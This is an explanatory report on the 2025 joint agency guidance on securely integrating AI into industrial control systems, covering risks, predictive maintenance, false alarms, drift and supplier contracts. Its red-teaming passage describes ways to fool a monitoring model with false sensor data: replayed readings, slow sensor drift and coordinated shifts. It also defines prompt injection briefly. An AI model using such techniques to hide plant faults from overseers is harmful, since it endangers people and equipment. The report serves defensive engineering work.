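# The 2025 Joint Principles for Secure Integration of AI in Operational Technology

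## What the guidance is and how it describes industrial AI

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* is a 25-page guidance document on using artificial intelligence (AI) in operational technology (OT), the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. Nine cyber security and law enforcement bodies from seven countries published it on 3 December 2025. It is non-binding and intended for organisations that run power, water, transport and other essential services.

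The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), through its Australian Cyber Security Centre, led work on the guidance. They worked with the Artificial Intelligence Security Center of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, and the national cyber security centres of the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. No industrial safety regulator signed the guidance, although much of it concerns physical safety.

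The acknowledgements also credit BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks, Palo Alto Networks and some unnamed Australian critical infrastructure organisations. BP operates industrial plants, and the other five named companies sell network or security products, several of them for OT. Nozomi Networks, for example, makes software that monitors industrial networks for anomalies, and the guidance recommends anomaly detection. CISA and its partners do not state what each contributor supplied, and they disclaim any endorsement of companies or products. There are also good engineering reasons to recommend anomaly detection, but the list of contributors is relevant to anyone buying monitoring equipment because of the guidance.

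The agencies address "owners and operators" of infrastructure, but they also use "operators" for the staff at the controls. This report uses "operator company" for a company that owns or runs the infrastructure and "control-room operator" for a person who watches and runs the process.

### Operational technology at one pumping station

A pumping station might lift drinking water into a tank on a hill. A sensor in the tank measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that repeats the same short program many times a second. The program starts the pump when the level is below two metres and stops it when the level is above four. The PLC also reports to a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, the software that collects readings from stations across a region and shows them on screens. A control-room operator,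 perhaps thirty kilometres away, watches the readings and can start or stop the pump or change the two limits.

Separate equipment, with its own pressure sensor, cuts the power to the pump if the pressure in the pipe crosses a set limit, whatever the PLC or the control-room operator has commanded. Engineers call this equipment a safety instrumented system. At a small station it may be only a pressure switch and a relay, while a chemical plant may have a large engineered installation. Both are designed to be independent, so a fault in the PLC should leave the protection intact.

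If an office worker asks an AI system to summarise a contract and gets a wrong answer, the error has no effect until someone acts on it, and a colleague may well catch it first. If software at the pumping station sends the PLC a command to shut the outlet valve while the pump runs at full speed, the valve closes within seconds, the moving water stops abruptly, and the pressure wave can split the main. Nobody can recall the command, and restoring the software from a backup doesn't repair the pipe. The town still needs water in the meantime, so switching everything off until someone finds the fault, the usual last resort on an office network, does harm too because it cuts off the supply.

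A false reading can do as much damage as a false command, because the control-room operator sees the process only through the screen. Attackers have tried both. *Federal Agencies Update Warning on Iranian Cyber Actors Targeting PLCs* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Iran-affiliated groups disrupted PLCs in several US infrastructure sectors and tried to load malicious project files and alter the data on operators' displays. The victims suffered operational disruption and financial losses. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes a white paper in which the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition pointed to recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the devices there should never have been on the internet, and many had default passwords or none. These old weaknesses are unrelated to AI, but an AI system added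 to such a network inherits them.

### Safety and security as separate terms

CISA and its partners use "safety" on its own to mean only functional safety, which is protection from physical harm that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. The idea comes from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety-related systems. CISA and its partners also use a definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which covers death, injury, occupational illness, and damage to equipment, property or the environment. "Security" means the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems.

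At the pumping station, security and safety can fail separately. A thief who copies a month of tank readings breaches security but hurts nobody. If a level sensor sticks at three metres while the pump is running, the tank will overflow without any attack, because the PLC never receives a four-metre reading. An intruder who raises the pressure limit in the safety instrumented system compromises both security and safety, because the change breaches the integrity of information and removes a physical protection.

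The guidance covers a much narrower range of concerns than "AI safety" does in debates about advanced AI. The agencies define AI risk as the probability that adding AI to a system causes an event that harms the safety, security or function of infrastructure, combined with the size of the consequences. They leave out fairness, bias, ethics and misuse such as generating harmful content, and refer readers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework for those.

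### Which kinds of AI the guidance covers

The guidance takes its broad definition of AI from US law (15 U.S.C. 9401(3)). The definition covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The agencies count ladder logic, the diagram-like language in which engineers program many PLCs, as a form of AI without machine learning, along with one class of safety instrumented systems. By this definition, the two-limit rule at the pumping station is already AI, and so is a good deal of decades-old automation.

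The agencies define AI broadly but focus the guidance on machine learning, large language models and AI agents because, they say, these bring more complex safety and security considerations. Companies that run operational technology may also apply the guidance to older statistical models and rule-based automation.

A traditional statistical model fits a formula to data under stated assumptions, such as that a pump's power draw rises linearly with flow. An engineer can read the formula and see when it stops fitting. A machine learning model learns the relationship from examples. It can capture how vibration, temperature and load interact in a worn bearing, but nobody has written down the rule it applies. A large language model takes a question in ordinary language and composes an answer. Its developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. An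 AI agent uses AI models to decide on actions and carry them out. For example, it might detect the worn bearing, order the part and book the repair crew. The agencies say error-checking can help keep an agent's outputs within expected bounds.

The guidance does not explain why this makes safety harder, but the reason can be inferred. Engineers gain confidence in a PLC program by feeding it inputs and checking the outputs against a written rule. A learned rule gives them less to check against. When outputs are random, passing a test once is weak evidence that the system will pass it again, and an agent may have already acted by the time engineers check its output.

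### AI uses by level of the plant

The agencies use the Purdue Model to show where these techniques fit in a plant. The model sorts the devices on an industrial network into layers by their distance from the physical process. The table below condenses the agencies' own and adds the pumping station.

| Purdue level | Equipment | At the pumping station | AI uses that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|---|
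| 0: field devices | Sensors, actuators | Tank sensor, pump, valve | Source of data for training models or spotting large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs, remote terminal units | The PLC | Small pre-trained models for anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator displays | The display of the station's readings | Early detection of equipment anomalies, with alerts to control-room operators |
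| 3: site-wide supervisory | Manufacturing execution systems, historians (archives of process data) | The archive of levels and pressures | Predicted maintenance needs; recommendations that support operators' decisions |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT systems | Planning and purchasing offices | Language models and agents for workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data, including threat detection |

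CISA and its partners say that predictive machine learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data that has left the OT network. The guidance's table describes established and potential uses, and does not forbid a language model at level 2. It includes little about AI that moves the controls; the closest example is load balancing at level 1. Elsewhere, however, the agencies discuss AI that is "actively updating control logic", and they expect suppliers to sell devices with AI for modifying control. A company that runs OT and plans from the table alone would miss the riskiest uses that the guidance covers.

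A model's level affects how easily its errors can reach equipment. If a model in the purchasing office gives bad advice, a person normally has to act on it before it affects a pump, whereas a model inside the PLC can affect the pump directly. For the same reason, the agencies prefer push-based architectures, in which the OT network sends data out and the AI system needs no standing access to the network. An attacker who takes over an AI system at level 4 can then still steal data, but gains no path to the pump.

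### The four principles

The recommendations roughly follow the steps an operator company would take to adopt AI. The company must learn what can go wrong, decide whether AI is the right tool, settle who approves and tests it, and then run it.

| Principle | Subsections |
|---|---|
| 1. Understand AI | 1.1 Risks of AI and their impact on OT; 1.2 Secure development lifecycle; 1.3 Education of personnel |
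| 2. Consider AI use in the OT domain | 2.1 Business case; 2.2 Data security; 2.3 Role of OT vendors; 2.4 Integration challenges |
| 3. Establish AI governance and assurance frameworks | 3.1 Governance mechanisms; 3.2 Existing security frameworks; 3.3 Testing and evaluation; 3.4 Regulation and compliance |
| 4. Embed oversight and failsafe practices | 4.1 Monitoring and oversight; 4.2 Safety and failsafe mechanisms |

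The fourth principle has two titles. It is "Embed Safety and Security Practices Into AI and AI-Enabled OT Systems" in the introduction and conclusion, but "Oversight and Failsafe" replaces "Safety and Security" in the table of contents and the principle's own heading. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence* and NCSC-NZ's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which both announce the publication, use the introduction's version, so a search for one title will miss texts that cite the other. The principle's own heading fits the contents better, because its two subsections deal with how people oversee an AI system and what happens when the system fails. They open with the statement that "humans are responsible for functional safety".

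In its press release, NSA (2025) summarized the guidance as six pieces of advice. Operator companies should understand the particular risks of AI and integrate it only where clear benefits outweigh them. Where appropriate, they should push OT data to a separate AI system. They should also set up governance with testing and monitoring, keep a human in the loop for critical decisions, so that a person reviews or approves the AI output before it takes effect, and build in fail-safe mechanisms that limit the consequences of failure. The advice on benefits is blunter than the guidance itself, under which companies should assess whether AI is the most appropriate solution and whether an established technology would do. HSToday's *CISA and Partners Issue Joint Guide to Advance Secure Integration* quoted a warmer statement from Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of CISA, who saw "tremendous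 promise" for the performance and resilience of OT but said it must be matched with vigilance.

### The ten risks

Under Principle 1, the agencies list ten known risks of AI in an OT environment. They say the list is not exhaustive, and they do not rank the risks.

- Cyber security: attackers can manipulate data, models or software, for instance through prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that a language model reads.
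- Data quality: poor sensor data make a poor model, and a central store of good data helps an attacker to plan a precise attack.
- Model drift: a model loses accuracy as the process or its data move away from the training data.
- Lack of explainability: staff may be unable to find out why a model gave an output, which makes errors hard to diagnose and audits hard to complete.
- Operator cognitive load and unnecessary downtime: false alarms distract control-room operators and can stop a plant for nothing.
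- Regulatory compliance: the law may require an audit trail that AI decisions make difficult to produce.
- AI dependency: people miss what the AI misses, and lose the skill to run equipment by hand.
- Interoperability: an AI system may not fit the protocols and data formats of existing equipment.
- Complexity: AI usually adds parts to a system and makes faults harder to trace.
- Reliability: AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently, and it can present plausible inventions as fact.

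Although the guidance comes from cyber security agencies, only two of its ten risk entries, those on cyber security and data quality, mention an attacker. The other eight risks can cause harm without one, for example when a model drifts or a control-room operator gets bored.

The agencies' firmest judgement in the document is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Most of the other advice suggests things to consider, assess or encourage. The sentence about safety decisions appears only in the risk table, under reliability.

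Each entry in the table also lists the subsections meant to address it, but these references are incomplete, so the table is not a reliable index to the guidance. The reliability entry lists six subsections, while the AI dependency entry lists only the one on educating personnel, although the failsafe mechanisms in 4.2 are also clearly relevant when workers no longer know how to run the plant. No entry lists 2.3, on vendors, even though the agencies note there that some OT devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work.

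### Legal standing, predecessors and later texts

According to its disclaimer, the document "does not create policies, impose requirements, mandate actions" or override existing legal duties, and anyone who acts on it does so voluntarily. CISA and its partners do sometimes write "must", for example when they say companies must define the roles of AI manufacturer, OT supplier and system integrator, but under the disclaimer it has no more force than "should". Rules that already apply to a dam or a water utility still apply, with or without AI. How lawyers and regulators might use a voluntary text becomes a question once a utility has to approve a system. In October 2026, Greig reported, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition urged CISA to issue a binding directive with baseline standards for federal agencies' OT. Such a directive would not cover the private companies and local utilities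 for whom the agencies wrote the guidance.

Much of the content comes from recent papers. The agencies take the life cycle of an AI system (secure design, procurement or development, deployment, and operation and maintenance) from the 2023 *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, a joint paper by the UK's cyber security centre and CISA. They refer to ASD's 2024 *Principles of Operational Technology Cyber Security* for push-based architectures and the protection of plant data. Two 2025 papers supply further detail. *Secure by Demand* covers how to choose digital products for OT, and *AI Data Security* covers the data that train and operate AI systems. The guidance's contribution is largely to combine advice on AI and OT. According to the guidance, current international AI standards are broadly aligned to office IT. This leaves plant engineers without advice that covers both AI and the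 plant.

No revised version appears to exist. The version history has a single entry, "Initial version", dated 3 December 2025, and NCSC-NZ gives only that date. In October 2026 ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government business, still cited the December 2025 text when it reported on a new NSA paper about OT security. The agencies have published separate documents since then. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* mentions joint guidance on AI agents, published in May 2026 by agencies from five countries, not including Germany and the Netherlands. *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Collins, 2026) describes a programme CISA launched the same month on keeping essential services going during an attack.

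Later US federal texts may appear to cover a different subject because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, keeps the same statutory definition that the guidance uses and leaves older documents unchanged.

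## A model that predicts generator failures

In the guidance's one worked business case, a fictional infrastructure company wants an AI system that gives 30 days' warning before an industrial generator fails. Staff can then order parts and repair the machine during a planned stop. This approach is called predictive maintenance. Engineers service equipment when its data suggest wear, instead of waiting for a breakdown or replacing parts on a fixed schedule. The model reads data and makes recommendations but cannot operate any controls. The company can still lose a generator if the model fails to detect a worn bearing, and a good deal of money if it repeatedly flags healthy machines.

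### Whether an established technology would do

CISA and its partners write that a company choosing between AI and an established technology should compare them on security, performance, complexity, cost and effect on safety. The company should also consider whether it can maintain an AI system and how much extra hardware, software and security equipment the system would require.

The established option for a generator is typically fixed alarm limits combined with regular inspections. For example, an alarm might sound when the lubricating oil reaches 160°F. The method is cheap and needs no training data, and any technician can check it. However, the limit has to be above the hottest normal reading, so a fault that adds a few degrees at light load may go unnoticed for weeks.

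A learned model addresses this weakness by predicting the expected reading. Dewesoft, a supplier of measurement systems, describes a module that learns a hydro-generator's normal behaviour from historical data. The module uses the current power output, temperature, speed, water flow and pressure to predict expected values, mainly for vibration. The gap between the predicted and measured values, called the residual, determines which of five warning levels appears on a dashboard. GE Vernova's *How predictive analytics helped identify a developing generator cooling issue* describes a power plant where the company's software flagged generator oil about 6°F hotter than expected. The highest reading, 157°F, was still below the site's alarm limit of 160°F. This example shows that the method can flag a problem before a fixed alarm would, but not how often it does, because GE Vernova sells the software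 and chose the example.

Some options fall between a fixed limit and a learned model. *PumpSpectra* describes a tool that uses rules to diagnose faults in centrifugal pumps from the motor's electric current. The tool reached 91.2% accuracy over 40 operating points, with a 3.8% false-positive rate. The sample is small, and the confidence interval on the accuracy runs from 78% to 97%. But an engineer can trace each diagnosis to a rule, which makes the tool easier to audit and correct.

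Newer methods don't reliably detect more, either. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on records from a real sodium thermal-hydraulic facility. He added artificial disturbances, modelled on cyber attacks, to readings from normal operation. With the false-positive rate held to 0.1%, classical detectors reached 100% detection on six of the seven simulated disturbances at the second of four severity levels. Neural networks reached 89% or better on only two. On the real facility's data, detection rates fell unevenly and the neural networks ranked last. Because the disturbances imitated attacks rather than faults such as worn bearings, these rates don't carry over to generators, but they are a good reason to ask a supplier for results from a working plant alongside those of a simple statistical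 method. *Decision-Aware Multi-Horizon Fault Prediction for Photovoltaic Inverters* similarly criticises research on solar equipment for lacking comparisons with simpler models, which makes the value of complex ones hard to judge.

Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues (2025) write in *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation* that current monitoring systems for rotating machinery detect most faults, but that users consider less than 20% of the alarms informative. Analysts at two large process companies in northern Sweden and at an equipment supplier told the researchers they wanted fewer false alarms, particularly from faulty cables and sensors. AI would help companies like these more by reducing useless alarms than by improving detection.

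The guidance's worked example omits this comparison. It starts with "Use an AI system" and lists no alternative that the company compared it with. A company with one generator, working alarms and nobody who can retrain a model could reasonably decide against AI at this point.

### The requirements and targets

The fictional company has high downtime and maintenance costs. It needs historical sensor readings and maintenance records, the ability to process large datasets in near real time, and reliable predictions of failures. It must protect the collected data in transit and at rest, and log any access or change. False alarms must be rare, and all alarms must include enough context for staff to act on them without tiring of them. The project succeeds if downtime falls by 25%, maintenance costs fall by 15% and overall equipment effectiveness rises by 10%.

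In this case, data aggregation also must not exceed an "80% network bandwidth threshold", which is ambiguous. It could mean that all traffic together must not exceed 80% of the network's capacity, or that the AI data alone may use up to 80%, leaving as little as 20% for everything else. The first reading is an ordinary engineering margin, but the second would be reckless on a network that also carries commands to breakers.

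The agencies give neither a baseline nor a period for any of the three targets, and the targets fit together poorly. Engineers usually calculate overall equipment effectiveness by multiplying a machine's availability by its performance while running and the quality of its output. If a generator is down 5% of the time, cutting that downtime by a quarter raises availability from 95% to 96.25%, an improvement of about 1.3%. For the same cut to deliver the whole 10% improvement in effectiveness, the generator would have to be down about 29% of the time initially. With 5% downtime, most of the gain would have to come from better performance or output quality, and it isn't obvious how a failure warning would provide that.

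Chance also makes the downtime target hard to verify. Suppose a company averages 24 generator failures a year, all equally long. A 25% reduction in downtime would mean 18 failures, but if failures occur independently, the yearly count typically varies by about five above or below 24 without any change in maintenance. A drop to 18 in one year would therefore be weak evidence that the model helped. The case concerns a single generator, which may run for years without failing, so its owner could hardly measure the model's detection rate.

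Large organisations also struggle to measure results. *Military Readiness* (2022), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the US military services reported successes with predictive maintenance but generally lacked metrics to evaluate it. GAO recommended that the Army, the Navy, the Marine Corps and the Air Force each set quantifiable metrics and goals. In January 2026, it still listed these recommendations as open for every service except the Navy.

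The only risk listed in the business case is that the company replaces equipment too early. It leaves out the risk that the model misses a failure, which can wreck the generator and cut power to whatever depends on it. Elsewhere, the agencies tell companies to work out what false positives and false negatives to expect. Anyone who uses the case as a template should add the risk of missed failures and decide which conventional alarms will stay on regardless of what the model predicts.

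### Base rates and false alarms

CISA and its partners call it "vital" to understand when an AI system can fail, including how its false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. A false positive here is an alarm about a healthy generator, and the base rate depends on how common real failures are. The agencies give no example, so the numbers in the following one are invented.

A company has 200 generators, of which 2 will fail in the next 30 days. Its model detects 90% of coming failures, so on average it flags 1.8 and misses 0.2. The number of false alarms depends on the share of the 198 healthy generators that the model wrongly flags.

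| False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |
| 0.5% | 1.8 | 0.99 | 65% |

In general, if a fraction *f* of machines will fail, and the model detects a fraction *d* of those and wrongly flags a fraction *p* of the healthy ones, the share of alarms that are correct is *df* / (*df* + *p*(1 − *f*)). When *f* is small, the share depends far more on *p* than on *d*. At a 5% false-positive rate, perfect detection would raise the share only from 15% to 17%.

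Benchmarks can hide this effect because failures are much more common in them than in a plant. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) reports 96% detection and a 4% false-positive rate on a set in which 25 engines needed maintenance. The model caught 24 of them and raised 3 false alarms, so 89% of its alarms were correct. The same rates would give about 1.9 correct alarms and 7.9 false ones for the 200 generators, so only 20% of the alarms would be correct.

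Recordings from a working plant show the same thing. *From Noise to Knowledge* (2025) tested models on about an hour of sound from a pumped-storage hydropower plant, including a five-second unusual event as the plant switched from generating to pumping. The best model, a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal sound, identified all 43 samples from the event but also raised 150 false alarms, so only 22% of its alarms were correct. A simpler clustering method missed 6 of the samples and raised 156 false alarms. The event was a transient noise, not a breakdown, so the study provides more evidence about false alarms than about preventing failures.

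To interpret a supplier's false-positive rate, a buyer also needs to know how often the model runs. A detector that runs every 30 seconds produces 2,880 results a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it raises about three false alarms a day for a single machine, and at 1%, about 29. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) describes a failure predictor that ran every 20 minutes for a month on a cluster of more than 10,000 graphics processors. If it scored every processor each time, it made over 700,000 predictions a day, and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would have produced about seven false alarms daily. Each alert could lead to moved workloads, diagnostics and manual inspection, so the engineers set the alarm threshold to maximize the share of alerts that were correct while maintaining a minimum detection rate.

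Whether 15% correct alarms is good enough depends on how staff respond to an alarm. Suppose an unplanned failure costs 50 times as much as a quick inspection, and a warning averts the whole cost. With the 5% false-positive rate above, the company makes about 12 inspections and averts 1.8 failures, which saves the cost of 90 inspections. If staff instead take the generator apart after each alarm, at ten times the cost of an inspection, their work costs as much as 117 inspections and the company loses money by using the model.

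McKinsey's *Establishing the right analytics-based maintenance strategy* describes a loss of this kind at one company. Managers had expected to save over a million dollars a year, but a false-positive rate of about 10% produced 1,000 extra cases a year and eliminated the savings. Customers could plan their stops a few days ahead, but they had more stops and more total downtime. The account is hard to check because the company is unnamed, but the arithmetic is plausible.

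### Monitoring a model that can only read

The agencies give an example of monitoring a predictive maintenance model with read-only access to plant data. The monitoring combines statistical checks on the model's predictions with dashboards, an audit trail, red teaming and network controls.

Statistical process control checks for unusual predictions. Staff record the model's output over a period when they trust it, calculate the average and standard deviation, and set limits, by convention three standard deviations above and below the average. If the model usually predicts 10 hours of generator downtime a month with a standard deviation of one hour, the limits are 7 and 13 hours. Staff would then investigate a prediction of 20 hours.

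The outlier may mean that the model has gone wrong or that a generator is about to fail, and the chart doesn't show which. If the model keeps predicting 10 hours while a bearing wears out, its predictions never cross a limit. To catch that error, staff have to compare past predictions with what maintenance crews later found, a step the example does not explicitly include.

The audit trail allows such a comparison because it records the time, inputs and outputs of every prediction. The agencies want the logs to identify the AI system separately from ordinary machines and users, so that investigators can trace what it did. Ideally, the agencies would put the dashboards into the displays that control-room operators already use. Operators would then not have to watch another screen, but they would also see every false alarm.

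In red teaming, a company has people attack its own system to find weaknesses. Read-only access prevents a hijacked model from commanding the generator, but an attacker can still feed the model false readings. Blakely's disturbances would be useful tests of this, including replaying old readings in place of live ones, making a sensor drift slowly, and moving several temperature readings together so that the pattern stays plausible. Any of these could hide a failing generator. Network controls restrict where the AI system can send data, so an intruder who takes it over cannot simply copy plant records to the internet. Such copying is a larger concern when a supplier hosts the model.

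### Drift and retraining

CISA and its partners recommend setting safe operating bounds to catch model drift. Suppose the generator model was trained on two years of data from generators running near full load, and the company then starts varying their output to follow demand.

1. Healthy generators heat, cool and vibrate in patterns that the training data did not contain.
2. The model's expected values become wrong, and the residuals grow on most of the machines at about the same time.
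3. Warnings multiply. Crews inspect the machines and find nothing.
4. Staff raise the alarm threshold or stop responding, and a real fault gets lost among the false alarms.

Timing is the best clue, because a new operating pattern affects many machines from a date that staff can find in the operating log. A worn bearing usually affects one machine.

A new sensor can also cause the opposite error. If a replacement oil sensor reads 6°F lower than the old one, it cancels out a rise like the one in GE Vernova's example. The model receives a normal temperature reading, its predictions stay within their limits, and nobody gets a warning. It would help to train staff, as the agencies suggest, to check AI output against other evidence, such as a second temperature or vibration sensor, voltage readings or their own senses.

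*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends a separate mechanism to detect changes in the process. When it detects one, the system should suspend its anomaly decisions, retrain on data from the new normal conditions and resume. If staff know about a change in advance, they can schedule the retraining. The company has no AI warnings during the suspension, so its fixed alarms and inspections must still work. This fits the agencies' advice to set thresholds at which a plant defaults to non-AI systems, for instance when AI performance falls too low.

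The advice on retraining is harder to apply. The agencies tell companies to "continuously update and refine AI models with new OT data". Plant engineers normally approve, test and schedule each change, so that they can trace a fault to the change that caused it and undo that change. If a model updates itself every night, the version in use on Tuesday differs from the one engineers tested on Monday. The agencies also want companies to validate models in simulated environments before deployment, but they don't say how often to retrain, who approves a new version or how large a change requires fresh testing.

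One solution is to retrain often but release new versions only after a check. In the graphics-processor deployment, the pipeline retrained the model on a rolling window of 100 days, 80 for training and 20 for validation. It put a new model into use only if enough of that model's alerts on the validation data were correct. A generator company could also require an engineer's approval and keep the previous version ready to restore.

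Retraining on a short rolling window can hide slow wear. If a bearing deteriorates over six months, all of the latest 80 days of training data may contain the fault, and the retrained model learns the extra vibration as normal. *Improving operational reliability in hydropower units using incremental learning-based monitoring* describes a method that addresses this problem. The method updates a neural network with recent data while freezing part of what the network learned earlier. It then compares predictions under simulated reference conditions, so that a change in the predictions can indicate a change in the machine. The researchers tested it on over three years of data from a Swedish hydropower plant.

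### Claimed and measured savings

Suppliers advertise large gains. ABB's *Prompt action* claims that predicting failures can increase equipment uptime by up to 20%. Avathon's *a large hydroelectric utility predicts rare hydro turbine failures* describes a utility that had lost $1.5 million in an unplanned turbine outage. Avathon built a model from two years of turbine data and found that it identified the failure more than a month ahead. That would meet the guidance's 30-day goal, but Avathon did the analysis after the outage. It is easier to find signs of a known failure in old data than to predict an unknown one, and one success does not show how many false alarms the same settings would raise.

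Published research can also offer little evidence of savings. *Attention-enhanced spatiotemporal deep learning for predictive maintenance in oil and gas assets* reports early warnings of bearing failure and overheating from only a few field events, and it estimates savings by assuming that downtime costs $3,000 an hour. *HydroPrior* evaluates warnings of bearing vibration against proxy events, and its authors say that validating it on real faults requires maintenance logs.

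Trucking provides more careful measurements, though the data are older. In *Decision-Making with Machine Prediction*, the economists Harris and Yellen (2024) studied a large private fleet that bought an AI breakdown predictor in March 2020. They compared the six months before the tool was introduced with a 20-month period that began a year after its introduction. The tool generated alerts from sensor readings and fault codes that technicians could already see. An alert raised the probability of an engine repair in the same week by 18 percentage points, compared with an average weekly probability of 10.5%.

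Repairs and breakdowns did not become significantly more or less frequent. However, repair costs appeared to rise over the same period, which could have masked the tool's effect. Harris and Yellen therefore built a model of how technicians weigh the cost of a repair against the risk of a breakdown, and used it to simulate the tool's introduction with costs held constant. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the technicians' estimated ability to predict breakdowns rose from 0.598 to 0.704. The simulated saving was $240 to $480 per truck per year. This figure depends on the model's assumptions, and a truck engine is much cheaper to inspect and replace than a large generator.

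The saving in this study came from avoiding unnecessary repairs, although nearly all predictive maintenance is sold on preventing breakdowns. Technicians learned more from the absence of an alert than from an alert, because it let them leave a healthy truck alone. The guidance treats early replacement as a risk of AI, but here the tool reduced it. If downtime rose and fell with breakdowns, the project would have missed the 25% cut in downtime among the guidance's success metrics. A company that tests a generator model should therefore also count the repairs it avoided and check how many of the machines it left alone later failed.

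## AI built into suppliers' equipment and cloud services

A company can't check a model's record unless it knows the model exists and can see its output. When the AI is built into a supplier's equipment, the company may lack either one. CISA and its partners give the example of built-in models that predict changes in a power grid's frequency. A company that only wanted a new controller may get an AI feature with it, without having compared AI with an established technology.

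Suppose the company that runs the pumping station has six stations and one engineer, and has to replace this station's worn-out PLC. The new controller, a hypothetical product, runs the same two-limit program as the old one. Once a minute, it also sends the tank level, flow and pump power to the supplier's cloud service. A model there learns how the station normally behaves, warns when a pump is clogging and suggests cheaper times to fill the tank. These warnings and suggestions appear on the controller's screen, but the model cannot start or stop the pump.

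### Buying, building or customising

The agencies describe three ways to obtain an AI system. A company can buy a finished one that meets its security requirements and that its OT supplier accepts. It can build its own, which gives it complete control over the design. Or it can work with a supplier to adapt an existing system to its plant. The agencies tell companies to weigh the trade-offs but hardly mention the drawbacks.

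The OT supplier's approval matters when the AI and the controller come from different companies, because if the water company connected another firm's model to the controller without it, each supplier could blame the other for a fault. Buying both from one supplier avoids that dispute, but the water company then depends on a single firm to run the pump and judge its condition.

Building a model in house would keep the readings on site, but the company's only engineer would have to collect the data, train and retrain the model, and secure the software, and nobody could take over if she left. A customised product could run on a computer at the station, but it would cost more than the standard one and might receive updates later. For a company with six stations, the realistic choice is between the standard product and a controller without AI.

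Whichever option a company chooses, the agencies apply the same four-stage life cycle.

| Stage | The agencies' advice | The pump controller |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | Consider security from the start, including coding, protocols and data protection | The supplier has already finished this stage, so the company can only ask for evidence |
| Secure procurement or development | Choose suppliers with secure practices, or develop the system with secure methods | The company agrees terms on data, updates and AI features |
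| Secure deployment | Segment the network, control access and verify that the system works as intended | The engineer decides what the controller may connect to |
| Secure operation and maintenance | Update, patch and watch for vulnerabilities | The supplier maintains the cloud model, and the company maintains the controller |

The last stage, the cloud model, is the hardest to control. An engineer can test a controller update before installing it, but the supplier can replace the cloud model overnight without changing the controller's software version. The agencies' list of demands on suppliers does not include notice of model changes, so a buyer should add it.

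### What to demand from a supplier

CISA and its partners tell operator companies to demand transparency about the AI in the products they buy. The table below lists those demands as questions about the pump controller.

| Demand | Question about the controller |
|---|---|
| Contract terms on AI features | Which functions use AI, and what can each one read or change? |
| Software bill of materials and model supply chain | What software does the controller contain, who made the model, and where does it run? |
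| Notice of faulty AI | How soon will the supplier tell customers that the model can give improper advice or take inappropriate action? |
| Data usage policy | May the supplier train models on the station's readings? Where do the readings go, and how does the supplier encrypt and store them? |
| Less dependence on the internet | Can the AI run on site, and what still works when the link is down? |
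| Control over AI features | Under what conditions can the company switch the AI off and on? |

Notice of improper advice goes beyond what suppliers usually disclose. They commonly warn customers about vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit, but a model can give bad advice without any such flaw. The supplier might learn from another customer that its model misclassifies a burst pipe as rising demand and recommends more pumping. No attacker is involved, so the supplier might never send a vulnerability notice, even though every station using the model has the problem. The agencies do not define improper advice or set a deadline for the notice. A contract could define improper advice as any suggestion that would take the tank outside its two limits, and require notice within three days.

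If the off switch is a setting on the supplier's website, the company can't use it when the link fails. Before the station goes into service, the engineer should turn the AI off and confirm that the pump still starts at two metres and stops at four. She should also check whether readings still leave the network, because switching off the suggestions may not stop the upload.

For cloud services, the agencies want contracts to cover responsibility for AI security, access controls, incident response and audits. They also accept proof of the supplier's regular security audits, which suits a company that cannot audit a cloud service itself.

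In January 2026, all of the same agencies except NSA published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which gives further advice on suppliers and network links. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) produced the document, which applies to OT connections in general and sets goals instead of minimum requirements. It tells buyers to consider whether they can influence the supplier's security design and whether the contract lets them enforce requirements for updates, monitoring and forensic investigation. Buyers should also know every technology in the product. If the controller contained an undocumented mobile modem, for example, readings could leave the station without passing through the company's firewall.

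NCSC also wants a written business case for each connection that names a senior person who owns the risk and records any new dependence on outside services. For the pump controller, somebody would have to justify the cloud link separately from the purchase.

### What a bill of materials leaves out

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software, usually with the supplier and version of each. If researchers find a serious flaw in a common encryption library, an engineer can search the SBOM the same day to see whether a controller contains that library, and disconnect the controller if necessary. Without an SBOM, she has to ask the supplier and wait for an answer.

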